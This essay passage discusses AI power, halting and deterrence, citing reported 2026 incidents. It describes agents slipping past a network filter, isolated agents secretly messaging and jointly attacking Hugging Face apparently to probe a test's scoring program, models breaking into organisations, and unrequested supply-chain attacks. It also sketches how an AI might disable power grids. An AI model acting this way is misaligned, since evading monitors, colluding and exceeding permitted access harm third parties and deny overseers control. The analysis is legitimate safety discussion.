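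OpenAI has shown that it can stop its own work. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, announced on 18 August, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. Later that month, OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. But the Associated Press linked this wider pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

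These pauses were temporary, and OpenAI chose to make them. They show that a company can stop systems running on computers it controls, but not that it could recover a copy running elsewhere or that one government could stop every company at once. Nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights.

Halting also becomes more expensive as more people depend on a system. OpenAI's pauses mainly delayed future products, and Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Withdrawing models customers already use would be a much bigger step. *The Business Times* reported in August that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, so withdrawing everything for two weeks would have cost it more than $1.5 billion in sales, and its customers would have lost money too. This is the start of a shared dependency,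 and it gives humans a reason to hesitate even though no AI system has threatened them.

### What AI systems could do to humans

AI systems have already broken into computers without permission. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

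Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Officials deciding whether to retaliate against an AI system could face the same delay. According to Axios, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, the problem in July was more in detecting the agents' activity than in being able to stop them.

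Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. The Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. A malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems.

On 1 September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. Later that month, the British government's AI Security Institute described tests of an earlier version with some of its safeguards switched off. *The Next Web* reported that the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of simulated runs, without being asked and against targets outside its task. An older OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs.

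These are signs of a growing ability to do damage, but disabling human society would take far more. An attacker would have to bring down many separate systems at about the same time and keep them down while people tried to repair them. Suppose an AI system had a 30% chance of shutting down each of ten regional power grids. If the attempts were independent, the chance of shutting down all ten would be about six in a million. A flaw in software that all ten grids used could make the chance much higher, just as a shared password could expose every copy of an AI system. Even then, people could restart some equipment by hand, and the AI system would also need electricity to keep running.

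Salib and Goldstein's judgement that current systems have low power therefore still looks right if low power means being unable to overpower humanity. Their definition also requires that humans can reliably control such systems, which is harder to accept after July, because an AI system too weak to disable its makers can still do things they fail to notice for days.

Mutual deterrence also requires an opponent that can make a threat and hold back if humans comply. The agents in July coordinated, which gives some support to the idea that many AI systems could act as one. But about 500 of the 1,200 did not join the attack, and those that did were not bargaining with anyone. METR thought their main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Humans could not have deterred them by offering to keep a promise or threatening to break one, because the agents had not made their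 restraint depend on anything humans did.
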